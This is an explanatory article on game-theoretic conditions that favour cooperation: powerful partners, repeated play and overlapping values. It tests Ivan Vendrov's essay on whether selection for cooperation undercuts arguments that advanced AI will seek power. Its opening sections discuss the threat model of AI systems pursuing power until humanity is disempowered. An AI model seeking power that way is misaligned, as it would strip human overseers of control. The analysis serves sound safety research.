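# Environmental conditions that favour cooperation over defection: other powerful entities, repeated games and overlapping values

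## The proposed conditions and the problem they are meant to solve

Researchers in biology, economics and philosophy study how competing parties can come to help one another at their own expense. Cooperation here means bearing a cost, c, so that another party gains a larger benefit, b. Defection means taking what others provide without bearing that cost. The review *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) points out that natural selection implies competition, so it should work against anyone who gives something up for a rival, and yet genes cooperate in genomes, cells in bodies and people in nation-states. Some environments must therefore favour cooperation, and it ought to be possible to work out which.

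In 2022, Ivan Vendrov's essay *Cooperators are more powerful than agents* brought this question to the debate over advanced AI. Vendrov labelled the essay "very speculative" and meant it to provoke thought more than to convince. Its main claim is that if the world selects more strongly for cooperation than for agency (planning and pursuing goals), then a well-known argument that capable AI systems will seek power may fail.

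### The argument from power-seeking

That argument starts from the observation that power is useful for almost anything. Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation and the acquisition of resources are aims of this kind. On this view, an AI system could end up taking control away from humans because control would serve its goal, even if it hated no one. A related belief is that agents, meaning systems that plan towards goals, will outperform systems that do not. *Why agents are powerful* (Kokotajlo, 2022) offered a theory of agency meant to explain, among other things, why AI agents should be useful for important tasks, and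 Vendrov's title seems to be a reply to it.

Philosophers have since examined the power-seeking argument in detail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its defenders tend to blend: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will in fact pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's example is that money would help with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. Thorstad concludes that the leading defences do not establish the third claim, which is the one the argument needs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the thesis but thinks it perhaps has little predictive use, because it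 is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Vendrov's objection concerns which agents will survive, whereas Thorstad and Tarsney ask what an agent would want. Even if power were useful to every agent, power-seekers could still become rare if they did worse than cooperators over time. Vendrov contrasts cooperation with power-seeking, not with agency, and expects future systems to have plenty of both cooperation and agency. In the discussion under the essay, Vendrov explained that cooperators look for interactions that can benefit both sides, while power-seekers try to win conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

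### Vendrov's list

Vendrov lists the conditions near the end of the essay, after arguing, partly from figures on biomass, that cooperators already dominate the living world. Vendrov then needs to explain why planning power-seekers do not, and offers three possible explanations. The first is that evolution got stuck, and planning agents are like bicycles, a better design that no series of small biological improvements would reach. The second is that some limit on computation makes planning a poor use of energy, so that an organism gains more from putting its next unit of energy into communicating with others than into thinking harder. The third, which Vendrov calls the most optimistic, is that cooperation is itself an aim that serves almost any goal, provided the environment is right.

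An environment selects more strongly for cooperation, on Vendrov's account, when it has these properties:

- other powerful entities exist;
- the parties play repeated games, in which punishment is possible;
- the parties' values overlap, through genetic similarity, gains from trade or symbiosis.

The list also names communication bandwidth and means of precommitment, which lie outside the subject here.

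Vendrov thinks strengthening these properties is an underrated way to reduce existential risk, and recasts AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that software continues to be selected for cooperation with humans more than for power-seeking. Vendrov argues that such selection must be possible because real environments have already produced it, but offers no guarantee that it will continue.

How relevant this is to AI depends on which of the three explanations is correct, and the essay does not settle that. If evolution got stuck, human engineers can build what evolution did not, as Vendrov concedes. If the obstacle was a limit on computation, computers may not have the same limit. The listed conditions explain what evolution produced only if the optimistic explanation is correct. By contrast, Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among AI developers can favour the tendencies that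 Omohundro described.

### A single encounter

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each receives R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The average of T and S must also be below R, so that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

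The simplest case is the donation game, in which each player can give up c so that the other gains b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Defect | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

Defecting brings 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Either way, a player gains 1 by defecting, because they avoid the cost of cooperating. If both players reason this way, each gets 0, when they could have had 2 each.

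### Why defectors spread

Nothing so far requires players who reason. Selection is any process by which types that do better become more common, and a type's fitness is how fast it spreads under that process. Types can spread through reproduction or imitation. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that if people compare their payoff with that of someone picked at random, and copy anyone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference, the population changes by the same equations that biologists use for reproduction. AI systems also come under selection, even if no system intends to reproduce. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that model lineages replicate through deployment and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), vary through training, and compete for computing resources, capital and attention.

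The equations in question are the replicator dynamics, the rule that a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a version that moves one generation at a time. Let p be the share of cooperators, W_C their fitness and W the average fitness of the whole population. The share of cooperators in the next generation is then

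p′ = p × W_C / W.

Now suppose a large population is half cooperators and half defectors, and everyone plays the donation game once with a partner drawn at random. Such a population is called "well-mixed". Everyone starts with a base fitness of 5. A cooperator is equally likely to meet a cooperator or a defector, so its expected fitness is 5 + ½(2) + ½(−1) = 5.5. A defector's is 5 + ½(3) + ½(0) = 6.5. The average is 6, so the share of cooperators in the next generation is 0.5 × 5.5 / 6, or about 46%. In the generation after that, it is about 42%.

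Defectors have a fitness advantage of 1 whatever the starting mix. Partners are matched at random, so both types receive help equally often, but only cooperators lose fitness by giving it. The base fitness of 5 affects only how fast defectors take over. In a small population the gap is slightly larger, because a cooperator cannot receive its own help. By Nowak's formulas, the gap is 1⅓ in a population of ten.

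Invasion is the spread of a rare type in a population made up of another type, and here only defectors can invade. If defectors make up 1% of a population of cooperators, their share rises to 1.14% after one generation and reaches half after a little over thirty. If cooperators make up 1% of a population of defectors, their share falls to 0.8% after one generation and keeps falling. As defectors spread, selection steadily lowers the population's average fitness from its maximum of 7, when all cooperate, to its minimum of 5, when all defect.

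An AI system that helps people can face the same problem. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI lineage that benefits humans gives up some of its own growth to do so. If the humans then prosper and support all AI systems equally, competing lineages receive the same support without giving up any growth, so they grow faster than the helpful lineage.

### What the conditions change

The payoffs in the table and the random draw of partners together produce this result. Any condition that favours cooperation has to change at least one of them.

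In the early 1990s, Nowak and Robert May ran a simulation that shows how much it can matter who plays whom. They put the players on a grid and let each play only with its neighbours. Defecting remained the better move in any single encounter. With the temptation set at 2.8 and the reward at 1.1, defectors took over the grid within about six generations, just as in a well-mixed population. With the temptation at 1.2 and the same reward, cooperators survived indefinitely in clusters alongside the defectors. At settings in between, patches of each type kept invading the other and the grid never settled.

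Most of Vendrov's conditions change the payoffs instead. A powerful partner has more help to give and can do more damage in return, so exploiting it may do the exploiter more harm than good. When the same two parties will meet again, a party that defects now can lose the other's help later or be punished. Trade and symbiosis tie one party's success to the other's, so some of the benefit a party gives away comes back to it. Genetic similarity is the condition that changes who meets whom, because help between relatives reaches other carriers of the helping gene more often than it would by chance.

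### Three claims in one

Vendrov's phrase "select more for cooperation" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that cooperation can be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. Biologists usually require slightly more, because in an equilibrium someone who changes strategy may do just as well as everyone else. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both use a new method and 1 each in every other case. A population using the old method is in equilibrium, since a lone innovator earns 1 like everyone else. But because the innovator does no worse than the others, the new method can persist until a second innovator appears. When the two meet, they earn 2 each, and the new method spreads. An evolutionarily stable strategy prevents this because, once everyone uses it, any sufficiently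 small group of newcomers using a different strategy does strictly worse than the residents.

A stronger claim is that cooperation can invade when it is rare. Cooperation can be stable without being able to invade. Suppose cooperators find a way to reduce a defector's payoff against them from 3 to 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. A lone defector among cooperators now earns 1 while they earn 2, so cooperation is stable. But a lone cooperator among defectors still earns −1 while they earn 0, so it dies out. Cooperators spread if they make up more than half the population and decline if they make up less, so this environment protects cooperation that is already common but doesn't help it get started.

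The lower the tipping point, the more the environment helps cooperators. If a defector got −1 instead of 1 from meeting a cooperator, the tipping point would fall to one quarter. Nowak calls cooperators "advantageous" when the tipping point is below one third, because a single cooperator in a finite population of defectors is then more likely to take over than a type with no advantage or disadvantage, at least when selection is weak. The cooperator still needs luck to get past the tipping point. In the most favourable environments there is no tipping point, and cooperators do better than defectors whatever their share of the population.

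Vendrov's argument needs cooperation to outcompete power-seeking. The models above cannot show this by themselves, because they compare cooperators with defectors, and theorems about the donation game assume that the players and payoffs are fixed. A defector takes the benefit without giving anything back, whereas a power-seeker may cooperate for as long as others are strong enough to make that worthwhile, then use what it has gained to change the payoffs or remove the other players.

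In one respect, though, the claim is less demanding than it seems. If Thorstad is right that the danger comes only from agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, then selection has to weed out only those agents, not every system that likes to have resources. Unfortunately, these extreme cases are also the ones in which Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most predictive, because the agents have a real prospect of near-absolute power. Whether an agent has that prospect depends a good deal on who else could stop it.

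## Other powerful entities: why a partner's strength matters

Vendrov's only reason for the first condition is that a dead universe has nobody to cooperate with. That explains why cooperation needs a second party, but not why that party should be powerful. A stronger reason is that someone who could do well by defecting will cooperate only if the partner can affect them, by giving or withholding help or by doing harm.

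Suppose that in the donation game a strong player can still give up 1 to give its partner 3, but a weak player can give only 0.5 in return. If the strong player defects, the weak player can stop helping. But the strong player then saves 1 in every round and loses only 0.5, so the threat doesn't deter it from defecting, however often the two meet.

### How unequal can the parties be?

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out how unequal players can be and still cooperate. They used a public goods game, which extends the dilemma to groups. In each round, every player i receives an endowment, e_i, and chooses how much of it to put into a common pot. Each unit player i contributes becomes m_i units, where m_i is the player's productivity. The n players share the pot equally, so player i gets back m_i/n of each unit contributed and loses the rest, 1 −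 m_i/n. Productivity lies between 1 and n, so a contribution always makes the group richer and the contributor poorer. After each round, another follows with continuation probability δ.

Players using a strategy called grim contribute everything until somebody defects, then never contribute again. Hauser and colleagues prove that if any strategy can sustain full contribution in equilibrium, grim can, so it is enough to check whether a player would gain by defecting against grim.

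Let G be player i's share of what the others' contributions produce in one round, and K the net cost of i's own contribution:

G = (1/n) × (the sum of m_j e_j over all the other players j)

K = (1 − m_i/n) × e_i

On top of the endowment, a cooperator earns G − K per round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so the total is (G − K)/(1 − δ). A defector earns G once and nothing extra after that. Cooperating is at least as good if (G − K)/(1 − δ) ≥ G, which simplifies to δG ≥ K. Written out in full, the condition is

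(δ/n) × (the sum of m_j e_j over all the other players j) ≥ (1 − m_i/n) × e_i.

The condition must hold for every player who has an endowment. Its left side depends on how much the others can contribute and on the chance of another round, while its right side depends on how much player i could save by contributing nothing.

If two players both have a productivity of 1.6, each gets back 0.8 of every unit either contributes. The condition becomes 0.8δ × (the other's endowment) ≥ 0.2 × (one's own endowment), so the richer player may hold at most 4δ times as much as the poorer one, or 3.2 times as much if δ is 0.8.

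The condition is much harder to meet for the richer player. If the two hold 75 and 25 and both contribute everything, the richer player loses 15 a round on its own contribution and gains 20 from the poorer player's, so δ must be at least 0.75. The poorer player loses 5 and gains 60, and would cooperate even if the chance of another round were one in twelve. If the endowments were 85 and 15, the richer player would lose 17 and gain 12, and no amount of repetition would make that worthwhile. In every game in the general model, full contribution is never an equilibrium if one player holds too large a share of the total.

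Some cooperation can survive beyond this limit, but a weak party can obtain it only in proportion to what it has to offer. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a version of the game without budgets, whether the players' contributions can last depends only on their relative size. When δ is 0.8, a player with an endowment of 85 could therefore contribute up to 48 in return for a partner's 15. With endowments of 99 and 1, the stronger player's maximum falls to 3.2.

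Mistakes make the limit stricter. If one grim player fails to contribute by accident, cooperation ends for good. In the simulations of Hauser and colleagues, where players sometimes made such errors, cooperation evolved mainly through a more forgiving strategy, win-stay lose-shift. Its users contribute everything after a round in which all players gave the same share of their endowments, and nothing otherwise. A single defection therefore interrupts cooperation for only one round. This weaker punishment makes defecting more attractive, so the condition becomes δ(G − K) ≥ K. In the two-player example, the richer player may hold at most 4δ/(1 + δ) times as much as the poorer one. This limit is about 1.8 times when δ is 0.8, and never more than twice.

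### More partners, and more productive ones

Having more partners doesn't always help. With n equally endowed players of the same productivity m, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (n − m) / ((n − 1) × m).

If m stays at 1.6, two players need a δ of at least 0.25, three need 0.44, four need 0.5 and ten need 0.58. The requirement rises towards 0.625 as the group grows, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of their own contribution and so saves more by defecting.

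This result assumes that a larger group has to divide the same benefit among more people. Some goods, such as a published discovery, are worth the same to each user however many people use them. If every unit contributed brought 0.8 to each member regardless of group size, the required δ would fall from 0.25 with two players to 0.125 with three, because a defector would lose the future contributions of two partners instead of one. Other powerful parties therefore strengthen cooperation more reliably when their contributions add up than when they compete for shares of a fixed benefit.

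Differences in productivity can also reverse the effect of inequality, so that unequal endowments make cooperation easier. Suppose one player has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3. The first gets back 0.95 of each unit they contribute and has little reason to defect, while the second gets back only 0.65. With equal endowments, δ must be at least 0.37 to keep the less productive player from defecting. If the more productive player has an endowment of 75 and the other has 25, a δ of 0.23 is enough. The best division gives the more productive player about 2.2 times as much as the other, which lowers the minimum δ to 0.17.

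If the less productive player has the endowment of 75, however, that player gives up 26.25 a round under full contribution and gets only 23.75 in return, so full contribution cannot be an equilibrium at any δ. Cooperation depends on how much the stronger party gives up by cooperating, compared with what the weaker one can offer. More inequality can also raise total output without making cooperation safer. Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, found that the most resilient division of endowments is less unequal than the one that maximises the group's welfare.

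An arrangement that makes cooperation stable may also leave somebody with no influence. In one three-player example, Hauser and colleagues give the most productive player four fifths of the total endowment, the second one fifth and the third nothing. This split makes full contribution possible at a δ of 0.3, whereas equal endowments would not. The third player has nothing to withhold and benefits only because the rules share the pot equally. In another example, where the players benefit unequally from the pot, a player without an endowment receives 0.15 when the others cooperate, less than the 0.33 that player would have had if all three had kept equal endowments and contributed nothing.

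### What happens when people play these games

To test the predictions, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people on Amazon's online labour market and matched them in pairs. The game lasted at least 20 rounds, and from the twentieth round on, each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. Players knew both players' endowments and productivities, and after each round they saw what the other had contributed. Of the 218 pairs, 203 finished the game.

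The table shows the results for the first 20 rounds and the lowest δ at which the formula allows full contribution. The surplus is a pair's total payoff minus its endowments.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ | Share contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 / 50 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 / 25 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
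| Unequal productivities | 50 / 50 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| More productive player richer | 75 / 25 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Less productive player richer | 25 / 75 | 1.9 / 1.3 | none | 45.5% | 23.1% |

When both players were equally productive, unequal endowments reduced contributions by about a third. Full contribution in this treatment needed the chance of another round, δ, to be at least 0.75, but from the twentieth round on it was only one half. The richer player also had three times as much as the poorer one, too large a gap for win-stay lose-shift to sustain cooperation at any δ. If δ is high enough, win-stay lose-shift can sustain cooperation in the three treatments where people contributed over 70%, but not in the other two.

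When the less productive player was richer, the poorer player gained much more from the relationship. The richer player contributed 39.7% of their endowment and earned 79.5 tokens a round, 4.5 more than they would have earned by keeping everything and receiving nothing. The poorer player contributed 62.9% and earned 43.5, a gain of 18.5. About 85.9% of the time, poorer players gave at least as large a share as their partner had in the previous round, compared with 44.9% for richer players. In about one round in eight, both players gave 25 tokens, which was the poorer player's whole endowment and a third of the richer player's.

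*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the main result in a larger experiment with students in Beijing. The surplus was again largest when the more productive player was richer, including in groups of four. But in games where the group earns a fixed reward once its contributions reach a threshold, unequal endowments lowered the surplus whichever player was more productive. Reciprocity mattered little in these games, because a group could reach the threshold without any threat of future defection. The difficulty was agreeing on how much each player should contribute. The richer player might think equal amounts were fair, while the poorer one might prefer equal percentages of their endowments.

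Most other experiments find that inequality reduces cooperation. *The (negative) effects of inequality on Social Capital* (Xu and Marandola, 2023) lists 18 studies. Fifteen found a negative effect, though one of these was statistically insignificant, and three found no change. In one of those three, everybody was free riding anyway. The rich often gave at least as much as the poor in absolute terms but a smaller share of what they had. However, these experiments mostly varied wealth, and a richer player in a public goods game cannot take anything from a poorer one by force.

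### Restraining a party that can take by force

*Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when some players are sure to win fights. Pairs of players contest a resource, and each player either fights ("hawk") or yields ("dove"). A hawk who meets a dove gets 1, the best payoff, and the dove gets 0.4. Two doves get 0.6 each. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one gets f, which measures how much its strength is worth.

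When strength is worth little, the players avoid fights by following a convention, such as hosts yielding to visitors or visitors to hosts. Once f exceeds 0.4, the top-ranked player does better by fighting no matter what its opponent does, so it stops following the convention. When Foley and colleagues let 20 players meet at random, more of the strong players abandoned the convention as f rose. At around 0.7 the convention collapsed, and the stronger half of the population always fought while the weaker half always yielded. The presence of a strong party therefore didn't help cooperation when nobody could resist it.

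One remedy is for weaker parties to combine. In 1993, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm described a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. He drew on accounts of 48 small-scale societies, whose members criticised, ridiculed and disobeyed overbearing individuals, and in serious cases removed, deserted or killed them. Boehm argued that these people were equal, despite differences in strength and ambition, because they kept would-be leaders in check.

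The public goods formula shows how much it matters whether weaker players act together. Suppose each unit contributed brings 0.8 to each of four players, three of whom have endowments of 10. If all three would stop contributing after the fourth defected, they can keep that player contributing fully with an endowment of up to 96 when δ is 0.8. If only one of them would stop, the limit is 32. The three have the same resources in both cases, but the fourth player risks losing the benefit of all their contributions only if they respond together.

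A coalition has its own free-rider problem, because confronting a bully is risky and those who stay out of it benefit too. The evolutionary theorist Sergey Gavrilets offered a possible solution in 2012. In his model, strong individuals take resources from weaker ones and so leave more offspring. A bystander competes with the bully too, so it gains if somebody stops the theft, especially in a small group. Selection can then favour a tendency to side with victims, and inequality falls sharply. But this works only if coalitions are very effective against bullies, because a bystander doesn't gain by helping a victim if the bully can defeat several opponents at once.

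Getting a coalition started can also be hard. In a 2008 model by Gavrilets and two colleagues, alliances often appeared suddenly once the group was large enough and its members were aware enough of each other's conflicts and good enough at persuading others to join. Alliances also needed loyalties that did not fade too quickly. Foley and colleagues point out that coalitions require coordination and communication, which depend on stable cooperation.

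They found that the weak can manage without a coalition if they can choose whom to visit. With partner choice, the convention survived among most players even at the highest values of f. The strongest player still fought everyone but received no visitors. The share of players who always fought peaked at about 20% when f was 0.7 and fell to about 15% at 0.9.

When rank was fixed, avoidance did not weaken the strongest players, because they could still visit others and make them yield. When Foley and colleagues let rank depend on accumulated payoffs, successful collaborators attracted partners and rose in rank, then became aggressive, lost their partners and eventually lost their power. Somebody was always on top, but no individual stayed there, and long-term inequality disappeared. All income in this model comes from dealings with others, so avoidance would be much less effective against a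 party that could produce what it needed alone.

### Equal power and war

Most statistical studies of pairs of states have found war more likely between states of similar power than between unequal ones, which is surprising if cooperation needs partners of comparable strength. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared pairs of states between 1816 and 1965 and found war less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger. The effect was smaller than that of several other conditions, including whether the states were neighbours and whether they were allies. Daniel Geller's 1993 study of long-standing rivals found that parity, or a shift towards it, was about twice as likely to be associated with war as a stable or growing imbalance.

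The direction of change may matter more than equality itself. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler examined the strongest powers of the past century or so. They found war in five of the ten cases in which one contender was overtaking another, and in none of the cases in which the contenders were unequal or stayed level, though ten cases are very few. Evidence on the international system as a whole is mixed. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found in 1972 that an even spread of power coincided with less war among the major powers in the nineteenth century and more in the twentieth.

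All of these studies depend on crude measures of national power. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel showed in 2019 that the standard measure, a ratio of the two sides' material capabilities, predicts the winner of a military dispute barely better than guessing. Some pairs of states that count as equal in the data were probably not equal in any way that mattered to their governments.

Even if the estimates are right, the absence of war doesn't imply cooperation, because a weak state may avoid war by giving a strong one whatever it demands. The findings that unequal pairs fight less and that unequal partners cooperate less are therefore compatible.

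It is harder to explain why equals fight at all. In the public goods game, a defector can only stop contributing, whereas a state that wins a war can take what the loser had and may eliminate it as a rival. Parity makes the threat of withdrawing help credible, but it doesn't remove the gains from winning a war. But war harms both sides, so they should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states may still fail to reach one if they have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it.

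For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both know the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, and any division that gives both at least 40 is better than war. But if each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. If the true odds are instead 95 to 5, and the weaker side puts its chances at 20%, it expects only 10 from war. The stronger side can expect at most 90, so a settlement is still just possible. Both sides have more room to be overconfident when they are evenly matched.

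Fearon's other main explanation is that states cannot always commit to keeping an agreement. A side that is growing stronger may promise to respect today's settlement but have good reason to demand more later. The declining side may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. This would help explain why Organski and Kugler found wars when one power was overtaking another but not when two powers stayed equal.

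In Robert Powell's bargaining models, published in 1996, the risk of war is lowest when each side's share of the benefits matches what it could expect to win by fighting. War is therefore least likely between equally strong states when their shares are roughly equal, and between unequal states when the weaker one has little. This suggests that neither parity nor imbalance of power is safe in itself.

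## Repeated interaction: how future rounds make cooperation pay

Two evenly matched players still have no reason to cooperate in the donation game if they will never meet again. Repeating the game can give them a reason, because each can stop helping if the other defects. They can also harm a defector at a loss to themselves, but the basic theory doesn't require this.

### How likely must another round be?

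If a player's partner uses grim, the comparison is the same as in the public goods game. A player who always cooperates earns R in each of an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. One who defects at once and keeps defecting earns T now and P in each of an expected δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

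In the donation game, T − R is c and T − P is b, so the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must be at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the players expect one and a half rounds, so a cooperator expects a total of 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as a defector gets in the first round.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the game that remains is the same in every round. As in the public goods game, no other strategy can sustain full cooperation at a lower δ.

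Impatience has the same effect as a lower chance of meeting again. If the chance of another round is 0.8 and a player values a payoff one round later half as much as one now, δ is effectively 0.4.

### Why a known last round matters

All this assumes that the players don't know which round will be the last. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) explains why players who do know will defect in every round. Suppose there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither player has any future help to lose, so both defect. In the ninth, both can foresee that nothing they do will change this, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first.

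Few people reason that far back, but they do respond to a known ending. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports that cooperation drops close to zero by the last round in laboratory games of fixed length, with no such drop in games that end at random.

### What mistakes do to each strategy

Other forms of conditional cooperation are less harsh than grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but forgives some defections at random. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected.

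The table compares them in the running example. In each case, both players use the same strategy and one defects once by accident.

| Strategy | Lowest δ for cooperation | After one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 0.33 | Cooperation ends for good |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.33 | The players take turns defecting |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in four | 0.44 | Three retaliations on average, then cooperation |
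| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.50 | One round in which both defect, then cooperation |

After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each gets an average payoff of 1 per round, half of what they got when both cooperated. Only another mistake can end this sequence. Either player would do better by forgiving the other, so the threat to retaliate is not entirely credible.

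Forgiveness limits the damage from mistakes but also makes deliberate defection more tempting. If generous tit-for-tat forgives a share q of defections, a partner who defects saves c now and loses (1 − q)b on average in the next round, if there is one. Cooperation therefore requires δ ≥ c/((1 − q)b). Even if another round is certain, a player in the running example can't forgive more than two thirds of defections without giving the partner a reason to defect.

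Win-stay lose-shift recovers quickly from an accidental defection. The accidental defector did well and defects again, while the victim did badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly and switch back to cooperation. The strategy's weakness is that it cooperates in every other round with a partner who always defects, so it loses 0.5 per round on average while the defector gains 1.5.

In simulations in the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that tit-for-tat could start cooperation among defectors but then gave way to more generous strategies. Those strategies allowed unconditional cooperators to become common, and defectors could then exploit them. Win-stay lose-shift is less vulnerable to this. A player who uses it and accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators don't spread.

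### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. Game theorists from five disciplines submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each of the 14 entries played every other, and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, and it won. Axelrod circulated the results, invited new entries and received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. Some were attempts to improve on tit-for-tat, but Rapoport resubmitted it and it won the second tournament too.

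Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its partner, so it can't outscore that partner in a single match. It won on total points because it cooperated with many programs that did badly against each other.

The tournaments show that a simple reciprocator can do well against varied opponents, but the conditions were very favourable. With these payoffs, grim can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 0.5, but δ in the second tournament was 0.99654, which implies an average of 289 rounds. The programs also made no accidental moves.

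The result also depended on who entered. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments of different types and found that none did well in all of them.

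### Repetition permits cooperation without selecting it

Game theorists call the central result about repeated games the folk theorem, because they knew versions of it before anyone published one. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a strong version in 1986. If players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further technical condition. In the donation game, a player can always get at least 0 by never helping, so patient players could average 2 each, but they could also settle on 2.4 for one and 0.8 for the other.

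Universal defection remains an equilibrium at any δ. A player whose partner will defect whatever happens only loses by cooperating, however many rounds they play. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't by itself determine which equilibrium a population reaches. This is a serious problem for Vendrov's argument, which depends on the environment selecting for cooperation.

It does, however, lower the tipping point. Suppose a large, well-mixed population contains only grim players and players who always defect. Grim players do better if their share of the population is above

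c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

In the running example, this share is 100% when δ is 1/3, 50% at 0.5, about 33% at 0.6 and about 6% at 0.9. It never reaches zero while the game might end, so a lone grim player among defectors always does worse than they do. To get started, reciprocators need luck or a way of meeting each other, such as living among relatives.

Reciprocity can also break down after it is established. If nobody makes mistakes, an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players does exactly as well as they do, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. If there are enough of them, defectors can invade.

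Some theorists have tried to show that evolution would select among these equilibria. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite several proofs, including one by Fudenberg and Maskin from 1990, that evolutionarily stable strategies must be cooperative under certain conditions. The intuition is that a population of defectors has no defence against newcomers who recognise each other by their opening moves, cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else.

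### Extortion

The folk theorem allows very unequal outcomes, and one player can impose some of them without the other's agreement. Theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this until Press and Dyson (2012) showed how in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Their zero-determinant strategies, named after a determinant in the proof that the player sets to zero, force the two players' long-run scores into a fixed linear relationship, whatever the other player does.

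For example, suppose an extortioner in the donation game cooperates with probability 0.6 after the partner has cooperated, and never after the partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a share x of rounds, the extortioner receives 3x and gives up 0.6x, for a net payoff of 2.4x. The partner receives 1.8x and gives up x, for a net payoff of 0.8x. The extortioner therefore gets three times as much as the partner, whatever x is. The partner still does best by cooperating in every round, because that yields 0.8 per round, while never cooperating yields 0.

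The extortioner can take only so much, because if it cooperated only a third of the time after being helped, the partner would gain nothing by helping. The partner can't escape by remembering more of the game, because Press and Dyson prove that against a player who looks back only one round, the partner can achieve nothing with a longer memory that it couldn't achieve with a one-round memory.

They also simulated a partner who learns by making small changes that raise its own score. The extortioner used a strategy that made its gain over the mutual-defection payoff five times the learner's. With Axelrod's payoffs, the learner ended up with 1.59 and the extortioner with 3.94 in all ten runs they show, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 3. A partner who understands what is happening can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, but refusing is useful only if the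 extortioner might back down.

People often do refuse. In a 2014 experiment by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but people cooperated less with them than with generous programs, which earned more in the end. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned the game, people cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. People may resist extortion in the hope of changing the other player's behaviour, which is pointless against a fixed program.

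### Why generosity does better in large populations

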